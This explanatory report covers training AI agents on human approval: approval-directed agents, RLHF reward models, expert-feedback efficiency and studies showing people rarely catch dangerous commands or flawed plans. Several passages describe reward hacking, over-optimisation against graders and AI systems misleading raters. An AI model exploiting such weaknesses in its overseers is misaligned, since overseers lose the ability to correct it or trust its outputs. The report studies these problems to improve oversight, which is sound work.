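# Human approval as a training signal: the difficulty of teaching an AI agent to predict and satisfy the people who rate its plans

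## What it means to train an agent on human approval

In training on human approval, a person directs an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions, by judging what it proposes or does. Developers use this method for tasks that have no ready-made measure of success. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but nobody has a formula for a tactful email or a well-planned holiday. Most people can still read two emails and pick the one they would rather send, and approval training relies on that ability. One version has shaped the large language models behind chatbots since 2022.

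The rater, sometimes called the overseer, is the person who judges the agent's plans. A plan is a set of one or more actions that the agent submits to the rater before carrying them out. The rater gives each plan a rating, such as a number from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent).

Suppose Maria has to get to a wedding in another city and asks an assistant program to arrange the journey. It proposes the 9.10 train, a change with seven minutes to spare, and a cheap, non-refundable ticket. She reads the plan between two meetings, likes the price and rates it 0.8. If she had studied the timetable on a free evening, she would have seen that seven minutes is tight and that the next connection arrives after the ceremony, and rated the plan 0.4. Engineering work that the railway has not yet announced will close the second line that morning, so the plan is actually worth about 0.1 to her.

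The word "approval" can refer to any of these three numbers. The 0.8 is the rating Maria gave, and the only one that enters the training data. The 0.4 is her considered rating, meaning the rating she would give under stated conditions, here an evening with the timetable. The 0.1 is the plan's real worth, which depends on the trains and not on anyone's opinion of them. More time would close the gap between 0.8 and 0.4, but not the gap between 0.4 and 0.1, because the timetable does not contain the fact she lacks.

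### The approval-directed agent

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an agent that aims at the considered rating in a 2014 essay, which readers can find as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates for each available action the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate:

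Arthur's choice = the action a that maximises E[R(a)]

Here R(a) is Hugh's considered rating of action a, and E is the expectation, the average of all the ratings Arthur treats as possible, weighted by their probability. Arthur can act without Hugh rating anything, because he predicts what Hugh would say. In the simplest version, Christiano has the agent predict Hugh's answer after "a few hours" of thought. He chose hours over years because very long reflection might change a person's priorities in ways nobody can foresee, while a few hours of thought stays close to ordinary life.

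A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks whatever action it predicts will best bring about some outcome, whether or not anyone would endorse the action. Christiano hoped that approval-directed agents would do less harm when they failed. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, he gets a half-hearted assistant, whereas a badly specified goal could give him one that works against him.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) express the idea in the notation of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. They write δ(s, a) for the rater's approval of action a in situation s, with δ(s, a₁) greater than δ(s, a₂) whenever the rater prefers a₁ to a₂. A policy, the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation, is approval-optimal if it maximises expected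 δ in every situation. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises total reward over many future steps, whereas an approval learner considers only the approval for its next action, because that rating is supposed to account for the action's long-term consequences already.

Uesato and colleagues explicitly assume that the rater knows the environment well enough to rate accurately. In their experiments, a computed signal stands in for the rater, so their results concern what a learner does with good ratings and leave open whether people can supply them.

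### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano himself named the main cost. The lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, since Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both:

quality of decisions ≤ min(agent's ability, rater's ability)

Suppose a chess agent finds a queen sacrifice that wins in twenty moves, but the rater, a decent club player, sees only a lost queen even after some hours of study. The agent correctly predicts that the rater would mark the move down, so it plays a more ordinary one. A stronger agent would play no better, because the rater would give it no credit for the better moves.

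The Arbital essay gives several reasons why Hugh would want such an agent, and most depend on the rating being hypothetical. Hugh can "oversee" many Arthurs at once without attending to any of them. The hypothetical Hugh can think about each decision for longer than would be worth it in real life. He can also rate smaller decisions. For example, he might rate a chess program's choices about which lines to examine next, so that millions of small sensible judgements add up to play well beyond his own. And he can have computers, assistants and hindsight, which are ways to strengthen a rater more generally.

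All of this raises the rater's side of the bound only if the agent can predict considered ratings. If it learns to predict the quick ratings Maria gives between meetings, it is limited by the judgment behind those ratings.

One way around the bound is to rate results instead of actions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give the example of Move 37, which no human would have recommended but which turned a game of Go in favour of the program AlphaGo. A person rating each move would have discouraged it, while a person who could only tell who had won would have rewarded it. Their approach assumes that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. The agent must then work out which earlier actions deserve credit for the result, a task called credit assignment. Rating single actions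 leaves this task to the person. Leike, Krueger and colleagues consider that a real loss, because it limits the agent's ingenuity and makes the user responsible for preventing harm in the long run.

The difference between rating actions and rating results is one of degree, and it depends on how the rater arrives at the number. *MONA* (2025), a paper on agents that optimise approval one step at a time, describes the range. At one extreme, a cautious rater asks, "Would this action help me if I had to finish the job myself?", and so rejects the start of any plan too hard for the rater to complete. At the other, the rater lets the whole plan run in the real environment and rates the actions by working backwards from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it has the same strengths and dangers.

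### A bridge that might collapse

Even a rater who knows everything relevant can direct an agent badly by using the wrong scale. Christiano's example is a bridge. Arthur has to decide whether to drive across it, and puts the chance of a collapse at 1%. Arthur also assumes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh's rule is to give 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, and that the alternative is a detour by a safe road. Arthur's expected ratings are:

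- cross: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

So Arthur crosses. Hugh's ratings would all be correct about which action is best, but the rule gives a fatal crossing and a needless detour the same score, 0. An agent that maximises the expected rating therefore picks the action most likely to be best, however bad the outcome if it is not.

Christiano offers two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably adopt both. One is to judge the decision by what Arthur knew: crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. The other is to let the ratings reflect the stakes. He gives no figures for this, but suppose Hugh awards 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse:

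- cross: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01
- detour: 0.9

Now Arthur takes the detour. Any penalty below −9 would be enough to make him do so. With a penalty of −100, he would still cross bridges whose chance of collapse was under about one in a thousand, which seems reasonable if −100 is a fair measure of the loss.

Both remedies require more from the rater. To judge a decision by what the agent knew, Hugh has to know which possibilities Arthur was weighing and why. To rate by stakes, he has to put a number on how bad each outcome is, using one scale for all of them. If Arthur could predict Hugh's every answer exactly, neither remedy would matter, because Arthur would be doing what Hugh would have told it to do.

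### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers have mostly trained models on human approval using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and others popularised its present form with a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of agents at work. For language models, Lambert (2025), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard recipe. Before using human judgements, OpenAI took a model that could continue any text and trained it on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it would answer questions instead of continuing them.

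In the first step, people see a prompt and two responses to it, and pick the better one. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing responses is less demanding than scoring them, and that scores tend to be poorly calibrated and to differ from rater to rater.

The second step turns the comparisons into numbers. Developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score r. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices:

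P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%, and at two points, 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P, where P is the predicted chance of each recorded choice. If a rater chose A, a model that scored A two points above B receives a penalty of 0.13. A model that scored A two points below B receives a penalty of 2.13, so training changes it much more. For InstructGPT, this step used about 33,000 prompts.

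The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 50 to every score therefore changes nothing, and a comparison between two bad plans does not record that both were bad. The size of a difference measures how regularly raters choose one response over the other, not how much they care. If every rater slightly prefers response A to response B, the formula gives A a much higher score.

In the third step the raters go home. The language model, now the policy, writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

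expected r − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with. The constant β sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that strays far from familiar text soon finds responses that the model overrates.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow in this last step. Under the objective above, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one half a point higher. The model then makes the modest error of predicting that raters will prefer the worse response 62% of the time, when the true figure is 50% or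 less. With β at 1, the policy gives the worse response 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become e^5 to 1, about 148 to 1, and the policy gives it more than 99% of the time.

This pipeline also gets the bridge example wrong, for the same reason as before. Suppose raters compare crossing with detouring in a hundred cases. They know which bridge is unsound, but the agent can't tell from the prompt. They choose crossing 99 times, so the fitted scores put crossing ahead by the logarithm of 99, about 4.6 points. The collapse counts only as one lost comparison. Raters who judged by what the agent knew would choose the detour every time, so Christiano's first remedy still works. His second does not, because a comparison records only which option a rater prefers and can't include a score of −100 for the collapse.

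Casper and colleagues give a more general case. Raters always recognise type A actions as worth 1. They recognise type B actions as worth 10 in 40% of examples, but overlook their merit in the other 60% and judge them worth 0. The average rating would be 4 for B and 1 for A, but A wins 60% of comparisons and so gets the higher score.

### How far RLHF is approval direction

A language model trained with RLHF comes close to Christiano's Arthur in one respect. Lambert describes the usual setup as a single-step problem, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response, and gets one score for the whole response, with no later situation to plan for. Uesato and colleagues give approval the same structure, if the response is treated as the action.

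Otherwise, Arthur and RLHF differ considerably. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, whereas the reward model is fitted to choices that raters made in the time they had. Arthur also consults its estimate of Hugh's rating at every decision, including new kinds of decisions. An RLHF policy has no such built-in step. Training makes some responses more probable than others, and those tendencies carry over to new situations. The KL penalty also keeps the policy near its starting point, so it is not trained solely to maximize the score.

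Christiano considered something like this in 2014. He called learning Hugh's approval from labelled examples harder than the other ways of specifying it. He thought the method was promising, but would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high.

### A 2023 survey of what goes wrong

When Casper and 31 co-authors published their survey in 2023, RLHF was the central method for finetuning leading language models. It is now one part of a longer process. Lambert's September 2026 edition places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks such as mathematics where answers can be checked and rewarded for being correct. Human ratings are still used for qualities that are hard to quantify, and the survey's classification of problems still applies to that part of the process. It sorts the problems by the step at which they arise, and separates those that better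 practice within RLHF could address ("tractable") from those that require a different method ("fundamental"). The table lists a selection of these problems.

| Step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Raters slip for want of time, attention or care; raters see only part of the situation | Raters judge difficult tasks badly; a system can mislead them; better feedback costs more |
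| Reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | One function cannot represent a varied society; the model can generalise wrongly from correct labels; optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking, undesired behaviour that scores well |
| Policy | Training is unstable; responses lose variety | The policy can fail in new situations even if every reward in training was correct |

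The rater's limits appear in the first row, but they affect the other rows too. A reward model that fitted Maria's ratings perfectly would return 0.8 for the train journey. Casper and colleagues distinguish human approval from human benefit. The model learns approval, and people can approve of things that are bad for them. Raters also disagree. The studies in the survey report agreement of 63% to 77%, among raters or between raters and researchers, and the usual methods treat the disagreement as noise. Testing does not easily expose these problems, because developers commonly test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results, and raters are likely to repeat the mistakes they made in training.

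The labels "tractable" and "fundamental" match the gaps in Maria's case only roughly. The survey classes haste, which separates her 0.8 from her 0.4, as a tractable problem. It also classes missing information, which separates 0.4 from 0.1, as tractable, presumably because developers can often show a rater more. It calls the problem fundamental when a person has all the information and plenty of time and still judges badly, which is Christiano's lesser ability.

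Casper and colleagues concede that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. Developers can reduce carelessness among raters, for example, but can't eliminate it. The paper's entry on cost makes the "tractable" label look even more doubtful. Budgets are finite, so spending an extra minute on each rating means collecting fewer ratings, a trade-off that Casper and colleagues call fundamental.

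## How few plans a person can rate

The trade-off between careful ratings and numerous ratings would matter less if developers could reuse ratings. In image classification, they can train any number of programs on the same million labelled photographs, because a photograph of a cat shows a cat whichever program processes it. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explains why ratings of an agent's behaviour can't be reused in the same way. Each rating applies to one agent's output, and if the range of possible outputs is vast, as it is for a system that writes text, a different agent will rarely produce the same one. Agents that act in the world also change their surroundings, so two of them soon face different situations and need ratings of different decisions.

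The problem arises even with a single agent, because it changes as it learns. Suppose Maria marks down every train journey with a tight connection. Her assistant learns to avoid them and starts suggesting overnight coaches. Her old ratings of the trains are still accurate, but the assistant no longer proposes those trains, and she has never rated an overnight coach. It can keep learning her preferences only if she rates its new proposals. Researchers call ratings of an agent's current output on-policy feedback.

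Developers could instead ask people to write good answers and train the system to reproduce them, since the same answers can be reused. Christiano objects that this treats every answer except the human one as worthless. The system has to answer as a person would, even when it could be clearest by using stiff, formulaic wording, or when it should admit that it doesn't know something obvious. The collection also lacks the messages users write in response to the system's own errors, such as a long explanation of what it just got wrong.

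### When the reward model falls behind

A reward model can score plans that no person has seen, but it is reliable only for plans similar to those that people have rated. Suppose raters prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and shorter ones after that, and the starting model writes summaries of 20 to 60 words. A crude reward model that can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better" will learn "longer is better" and predict the raters' choices well. As reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards 300 words, the score keeps rising, although the raters would have objected soon after 100. Another million comparisons of the starting model's summaries would hardly help, because nearly all would be between summaries of 20 to 60 words.

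Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this can happen whenever a reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere. Training fits the reward model to the starting model's responses, so it generally doesn't fit the policy's later responses as well as it could. Standard RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited ratings.

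One remedy is to reweight the old comparisons. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write response A, and twice as likely to write response B, a comparison of A with B counts six times. In tests on summarisation and chatbot tasks, this worked significantly better than standard RLHF, and it takes no extra human time. But the further the policy moves from the starting model, the more the result depends on a few old comparisons. If only three of the original summaries ran past 100 words, the reward model would have to learn about long summaries from those three alone.

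The direct solution is to ask people again. *PrefPI* (2026), which steers policies towards behaviour far from where they started, does this even for the rival methods it tests, updating their reward models every round with 50 newly compared runs of the current policy.

### Getting more from each rating

In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano suggests training an evaluator alongside the agent. The evaluator does the same job as the reward model in RLHF, but it keeps learning from new ratings as the agent changes, while the reward model in the three-step recipe stops learning before the policy starts. He also sees an advantage in comparisons over absolute scores, because a rater should become stricter as the agent improves. Someone would then have to keep adjusting the scores, but a judgement that one plan is better than another needn't change.

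He also suggests asking the person only about the most informative cases, which is called active learning. If the evaluator already predicts with confidence that Maria will reject a two-minute connection, asking her about one adds little information.

Finally, developers can use data that nobody has rated. In a companion essay on Arbital, Christiano shows how a cheap measure of success can make a few ratings go further. Call the cheap measure R and the person's approval A. The agent receives R in every trial. In a small share ε of trials, chosen at random, the person also rates the action, and the agent receives an additional (A − R)/ε. The average reward is then

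R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A

so the agent learns from the person's approval, although the person rates very few actions. Suppose R looks only at the price and gives Maria's train journey 0.8, while her considered rating is 0.4. With ε at 1%, the agent receives 0.8 in 99 trials out of 100. In the other trial it receives 0.8 − 0.4/0.01, which is −39.2. The average over the hundred trials is 0.4, as it should be.

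But one enormous correction among many small rewards makes learning erratic. In this example the reward has a standard deviation of about 4, ten times the error it corrects. If the approximate measure were wrong by only 0.04, the standard deviation would be 0.4, so a more accurate measure needs fewer ratings. Christiano proposes using the evaluator's prediction as the approximate measure and setting ε to roughly the size of its typical error. He expects the human effort to depend on how hard the person's preferences are to learn, not on how hard the task is. He presents this as an informal argument and says success is far from certain.

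### A second learner that can object

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a complete procedure for directing an agent with very few human reviews. It uses two learners, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system carries it out immediately.
2. In the other 1%, chosen at random, B decides whether to challenge the action. If B lets it pass, the system carries it out.
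3. If B challenges it, a person examines the action. A receives +1 for a good proposal and −1 for a bad one. B receives +1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
4. The system drops the challenged action and A makes a new proposal.

Out of 10,000 proposals, the system carries out about 9,900 without any check and refers about 100 to B. If B challenges one in five of those, the person reviews about 20 proposals, or 0.2% of the total. Even if B challenged every proposal it received, the person would review only about 100.

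Only reviewed proposals affect A's training, and A can't tell in advance which ones the person will review, so its best course is to make every proposal as if it will be reviewed. B receives nothing when it lets an action pass, so it gains from a challenge only if the challenge will probably succeed. If the probability of success is p, B's expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. If B estimates a 30% chance that the person will uphold a challenge, it lets the action through.

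The count of 20 omits some reviews. Christiano considers it critical that the person consult further agents of the same kind when reviewing an action. B checks everything these assistants propose, instead of 1% of it, and each challenge requires another review by the person. If each review involves two proposals from assistants and B again challenges one in five, each review leads to 0.4 more on average, and the original 20 become 20/(1 − 0.4), or about 33. With five proposals per review, each review leads to one more on average, and the expected total is infinite. These rates are invented, but they show that the scheme keeps the number of reviews small only if B seldom has reason to challenge the assistants.

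Random review is also unlikely to prevent a particular disaster. If one action in a thousand would be disastrous, 10,000 proposals contain about ten such actions, and the chance that B checks any of them is about 10%. A can learn from the reviews to avoid mistakes that recur, but Christiano acknowledges that for some problems even a small number of failures is unacceptable. He also expected a version built with the learning methods of the time to perform poorly in most domains.

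### The 2017 experiment

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the learned evaluator with real raters in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing the agents the true score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips, and chose the clip they preferred. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on the model's predictions, and the contractors kept receiving clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

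Human raters compared clips covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the robotics agents nearly matched agents trained on the true score. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the true score, because the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to complete the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

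The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took about 900 comparisons, which required less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether ratings must be collected throughout training by running a version that collected them only at the start. A computed signal supplied the ratings in place of people. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

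Ratings can become less frequent as training goes on. The appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a schedule in which the rate of rating requests halves each time the length of training doubles. The second million steps then need as many ratings as the next two million, or the four million after that. The later ratings let the reward model adapt as the agent reaches new situations.

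These ratings took little time mainly because a two-second clip is quick to judge. Language tasks soon needed more ratings. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports 60,000 human labels for summarisation, and a summary takes longer to check than a clip of a robot jumping.

### Expert feedback on stories and research plans

A detailed plan may take an expert many minutes to judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study tasks where experts can judge outputs well, but more slowly than a model produces them. One of their two tasks is very close to the subject of this report. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, receives a proposal for AI alignment research and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan must be detailed enough for someone to follow exactly and must fit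 into about a week of work. Ye and Benton took the proposals, roughly 300 for training and 60 for testing, from two research training programmes. In the other task, the open model Qwen3-8B writes 1,000-word short stories.

Stronger language models stand in for the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans and Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories. The expert model writes a detailed critique of each piece, then scores it from 0 to 100. For plans, 50 corresponds to the work of a median alignment researcher. A weaker grader, built from the same model as the writer being trained, does the routine scoring. In each round, the writer trains against the grader, the expert critiques a sample of the writer's current work, and the grader learns from those critiques before the writer resumes training. Without these updates, training leads to over-optimisation, where the grader's score keeps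 rising while the expert's falls.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. The expert's average score rose by 18 points for plans and 39 for stories. They then measured every cheaper method by the share of that gain it achieved:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score with full expert training − starting score)

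A method that raises the score for plans by nine points therefore closes half the gap. The table gives the results and the reduction in expert samples compared with full expert training.

| Method | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with no lessons from the expert | 39% | 8% |
| Expert feedback used only to improve the writer's instructions | 25% | 0% |
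| Expert feedback placed in the grader's instructions | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer samples | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on expert feedback | 100%, with 10 times fewer samples | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer |

The largest savings are less impressive than they look. For plans, the grader recovered 35% of the gap with the expert's feedback in its instructions and 39% without it. The method did help for stories, but almost all the improvement came in the first round. The grader's rubric was based on ten expert-graded stories, but choosing it from among the candidate rubrics took 800 more.

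Retraining the grader worked much better, but it needed a large first batch of examples. With too few, retraining made the story grader agree less with the expert. Two versions succeeded for plans. In the one that needed fewer judgments, the expert judged 3,000 plans at the start and 1,500 more in each later round.

To test whether the later rounds mattered, Ye and Benton also kept the story graders from successive rounds and used each to train a new writer from scratch. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories. Training with the first grader, which had learned only from such stories, didn't recover the full gap, but training with the graders from the second and third rounds did. This supports Ackermann and colleagues' account, since a grader's accuracy on early work did not guarantee its accuracy on later work.

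The expert's written comments seem to have mattered too. Ye and Benton trained another story grader to predict only the expert's scores, using as much data as the most successful version. Writers began to over-optimise against it within 200 training steps in every round, whereas the version that learned from full critiques lasted through rounds of 800 steps. In a separate test, a grader that learned from the comments without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. However, the score-only grader produced a number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment first, so some of their advantage over it may come from writing the assessment rather than from the expert's comments.

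The results come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The expert was a language model, whose judgements vary less than human experts' would. The plan scores are Opus's ratings of the proposed experiments, which may not match how useful the experiments would be if someone ran them.

### Whether to choose what the expert sees

Active learning, which means asking only about informative cases, did not help Ye and Benton. They chose examples for the grader's instructions from a pool of about 100 outputs, either at random, by how much the weak grader's repeated scores varied, or by how far the grader disagreed with the expert. None of these methods made the grader agree better with the expert. Two sets of instructions written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods did. The test covered only changes to the grader's instructions, so it doesn't show whether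 selection would help when developers retrain the grader.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues similarly trained three reward models and asked raters about the clips on which the three disagreed most, which on some tasks worked worse than choosing clips at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with one form of active learning on language models of up to seven billion parameters, using AI judges. Active learning brought little or no improvement in how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some runs of one small model from collapsing. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's current outputs are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to provide plenty of information.

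Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report a much better result in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small predictors estimated which of any two a rater would prefer. The researchers then asked raters to choose between the two responses on which the predictors disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the model did as well as one trained by ordinary RLHF on 200,000. The raters were simulated here too, by a reward model trained on real human feedback.

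This tenfold saving came from fresh ratings as well as selection. The ordinary RLHF model learned from ratings of the starting model's responses, while the new method used ratings of the current model's responses and chose which pairs to have rated. A version with fresh ratings but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF, though not as well as the full method. The evidence is therefore stronger for fresh ratings than for selection, which helped in this experiment but not reliably in the others.

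### The cost in working time

Hiring human experts to supply the scores in Ye and Benton's full training run would have been too expensive. Suppose an expert takes ten minutes to read and rate a 1,000-word plan. A run with 100,000 ratings would then take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The same number of comparisons at four seconds each, the pace in the 2017 experiment, would take about 110 hours.

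Ye and Benton used ten times fewer ratings for plans with no loss of performance, which would reduce the total to about 1,670 hours, or ten months. The threefold reduction that fully closed the gap for stories would still leave nearly three years of work. These figures assume that the expert rates the last plan as carefully as the first.

They also assume that a written critique takes no longer than a bare score. If critiques took 30 minutes each, 10,000 of them would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years. That is still much less than eight years, and critiques would save time as long as each took less than 100 minutes. A human expert therefore saves less time than the drop in the number of samples suggests.

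The writer also has to wait while the expert rates each new batch of plans. At ten minutes a plan, one person would need 500 hours to rate the first batch of 3,000, and 250 hours, or just over six weeks of full-time work, to rate each later batch of 1,500. Ten experts could finish a later batch in less than a week, but the grader would then learn from ten people's judgements, and the raters in Casper and colleagues' survey often disagreed.

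## How judgement worsens with workload and plausible plans

An expert who spends ten months rating plans is unlikely to judge all of them equally well. Long sessions make people less careful, and even an alert rater can miss the faults in a well-written plan. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from people who use AI agents at work, and only some of it applies to rating plans for training.

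### One dangerous command among routine prompts

A coding agent writes software, runs commands and edits files on its user's computer. Before a risky step, many of these agents show a permission prompt asking the user to approve or reject a single command. Most of the commands are harmless, so users keep approving them and eventually stop reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

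Anthropic measured the effect in people using its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

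Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. People caught it only about 17% of the time early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report group sizes for the early and late figures or explain what determined the command's position. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, part of the drop reflects who reached the fiftieth prompt rather than how tired they were. The study is good evidence that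 people can review very poorly after a long run of harmless prompts, but weaker evidence that users miss 86% of dangerous commands in their own projects.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (the earlier post gave 93%). This rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. The settings people choose are stronger evidence, because they show that users have approved many commands without seeing them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

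### How much one approval is worth

Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, that people catch 13.6% of those, as the testers did, and that they approve 97% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,603 | 297 | 9,900 |

Of 9,689 approved commands, 86 are dangerous, or about 0.89%. Before review, the chance of danger was 1%, so approval lowers the risk by only about a tenth. A rejection is more informative because it raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 4.4%, although most rejected commands are still safe.

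At the late-session catch rate of 5%, 0.98% of approved commands are dangerous. Rejecting 3% of commands at random would leave the figure at 1%, so a reviewer at this stage adds almost no protection.

The 1% is made up, and the calculation combines the testers' catch rate with ordinary users' approval rate. Users approve 97% of all commands, and their approval rate for safe commands is nearly the same if dangerous commands are rare.

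Weak review also makes approvals less useful as training data. Suppose a developer wants to learn from approvals alone that people consider dangerous commands worse than safe ones. Early in a session, people approve 83% of dangerous commands and 97% of safe ones. The developer needs about 35 decisions on each type for that gap to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. After 50 prompts, the rates are 95% and 97%, and the developer needs about 770 decisions on each type, roughly 20 times as many, each of which costs as much to collect as an early one.

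### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. If so, ratings of plans would be more useful for training, but there are other explanations for the higher rejection rate.

A plan tells the user more than most approval prompts do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the richest information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show one line of raw command text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever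 the script contains. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files, so even a rested expert would have had trouble judging it.

Another explanation is that people reject plans for reasons other than faults, such as wanting a different programming library or a smaller first step. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed developers who draft plans with an agent over several rounds, asking for more detail each time. These developers turn down drafts as a normal part of writing the plan. Bad plans may also be much more common than dangerous commands, in which case equally careful review would produce more rejections of plans.

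The 39% figure therefore shows that people object to plans, but not whether they object to the right ones. To find that out, researchers have to know in advance which plans are flawed.

### Whether people notice a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people recruited online. An assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, approve or correct each step as the assistant carried it out, do both, or do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

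The table shows how often participants trusted plans they could not edit. The ranges cover the two groups without editing access. The last column gives the success rate for the group that could neither edit plans nor correct steps.

| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79–89% | 78% |
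| Book a television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones, so their answers didn't help distinguish between the two. He et al. score people by how often they trust a sound plan or distrust a flawed one. The average score was about 50%, which is what someone would get by trusting every plan without reading it.

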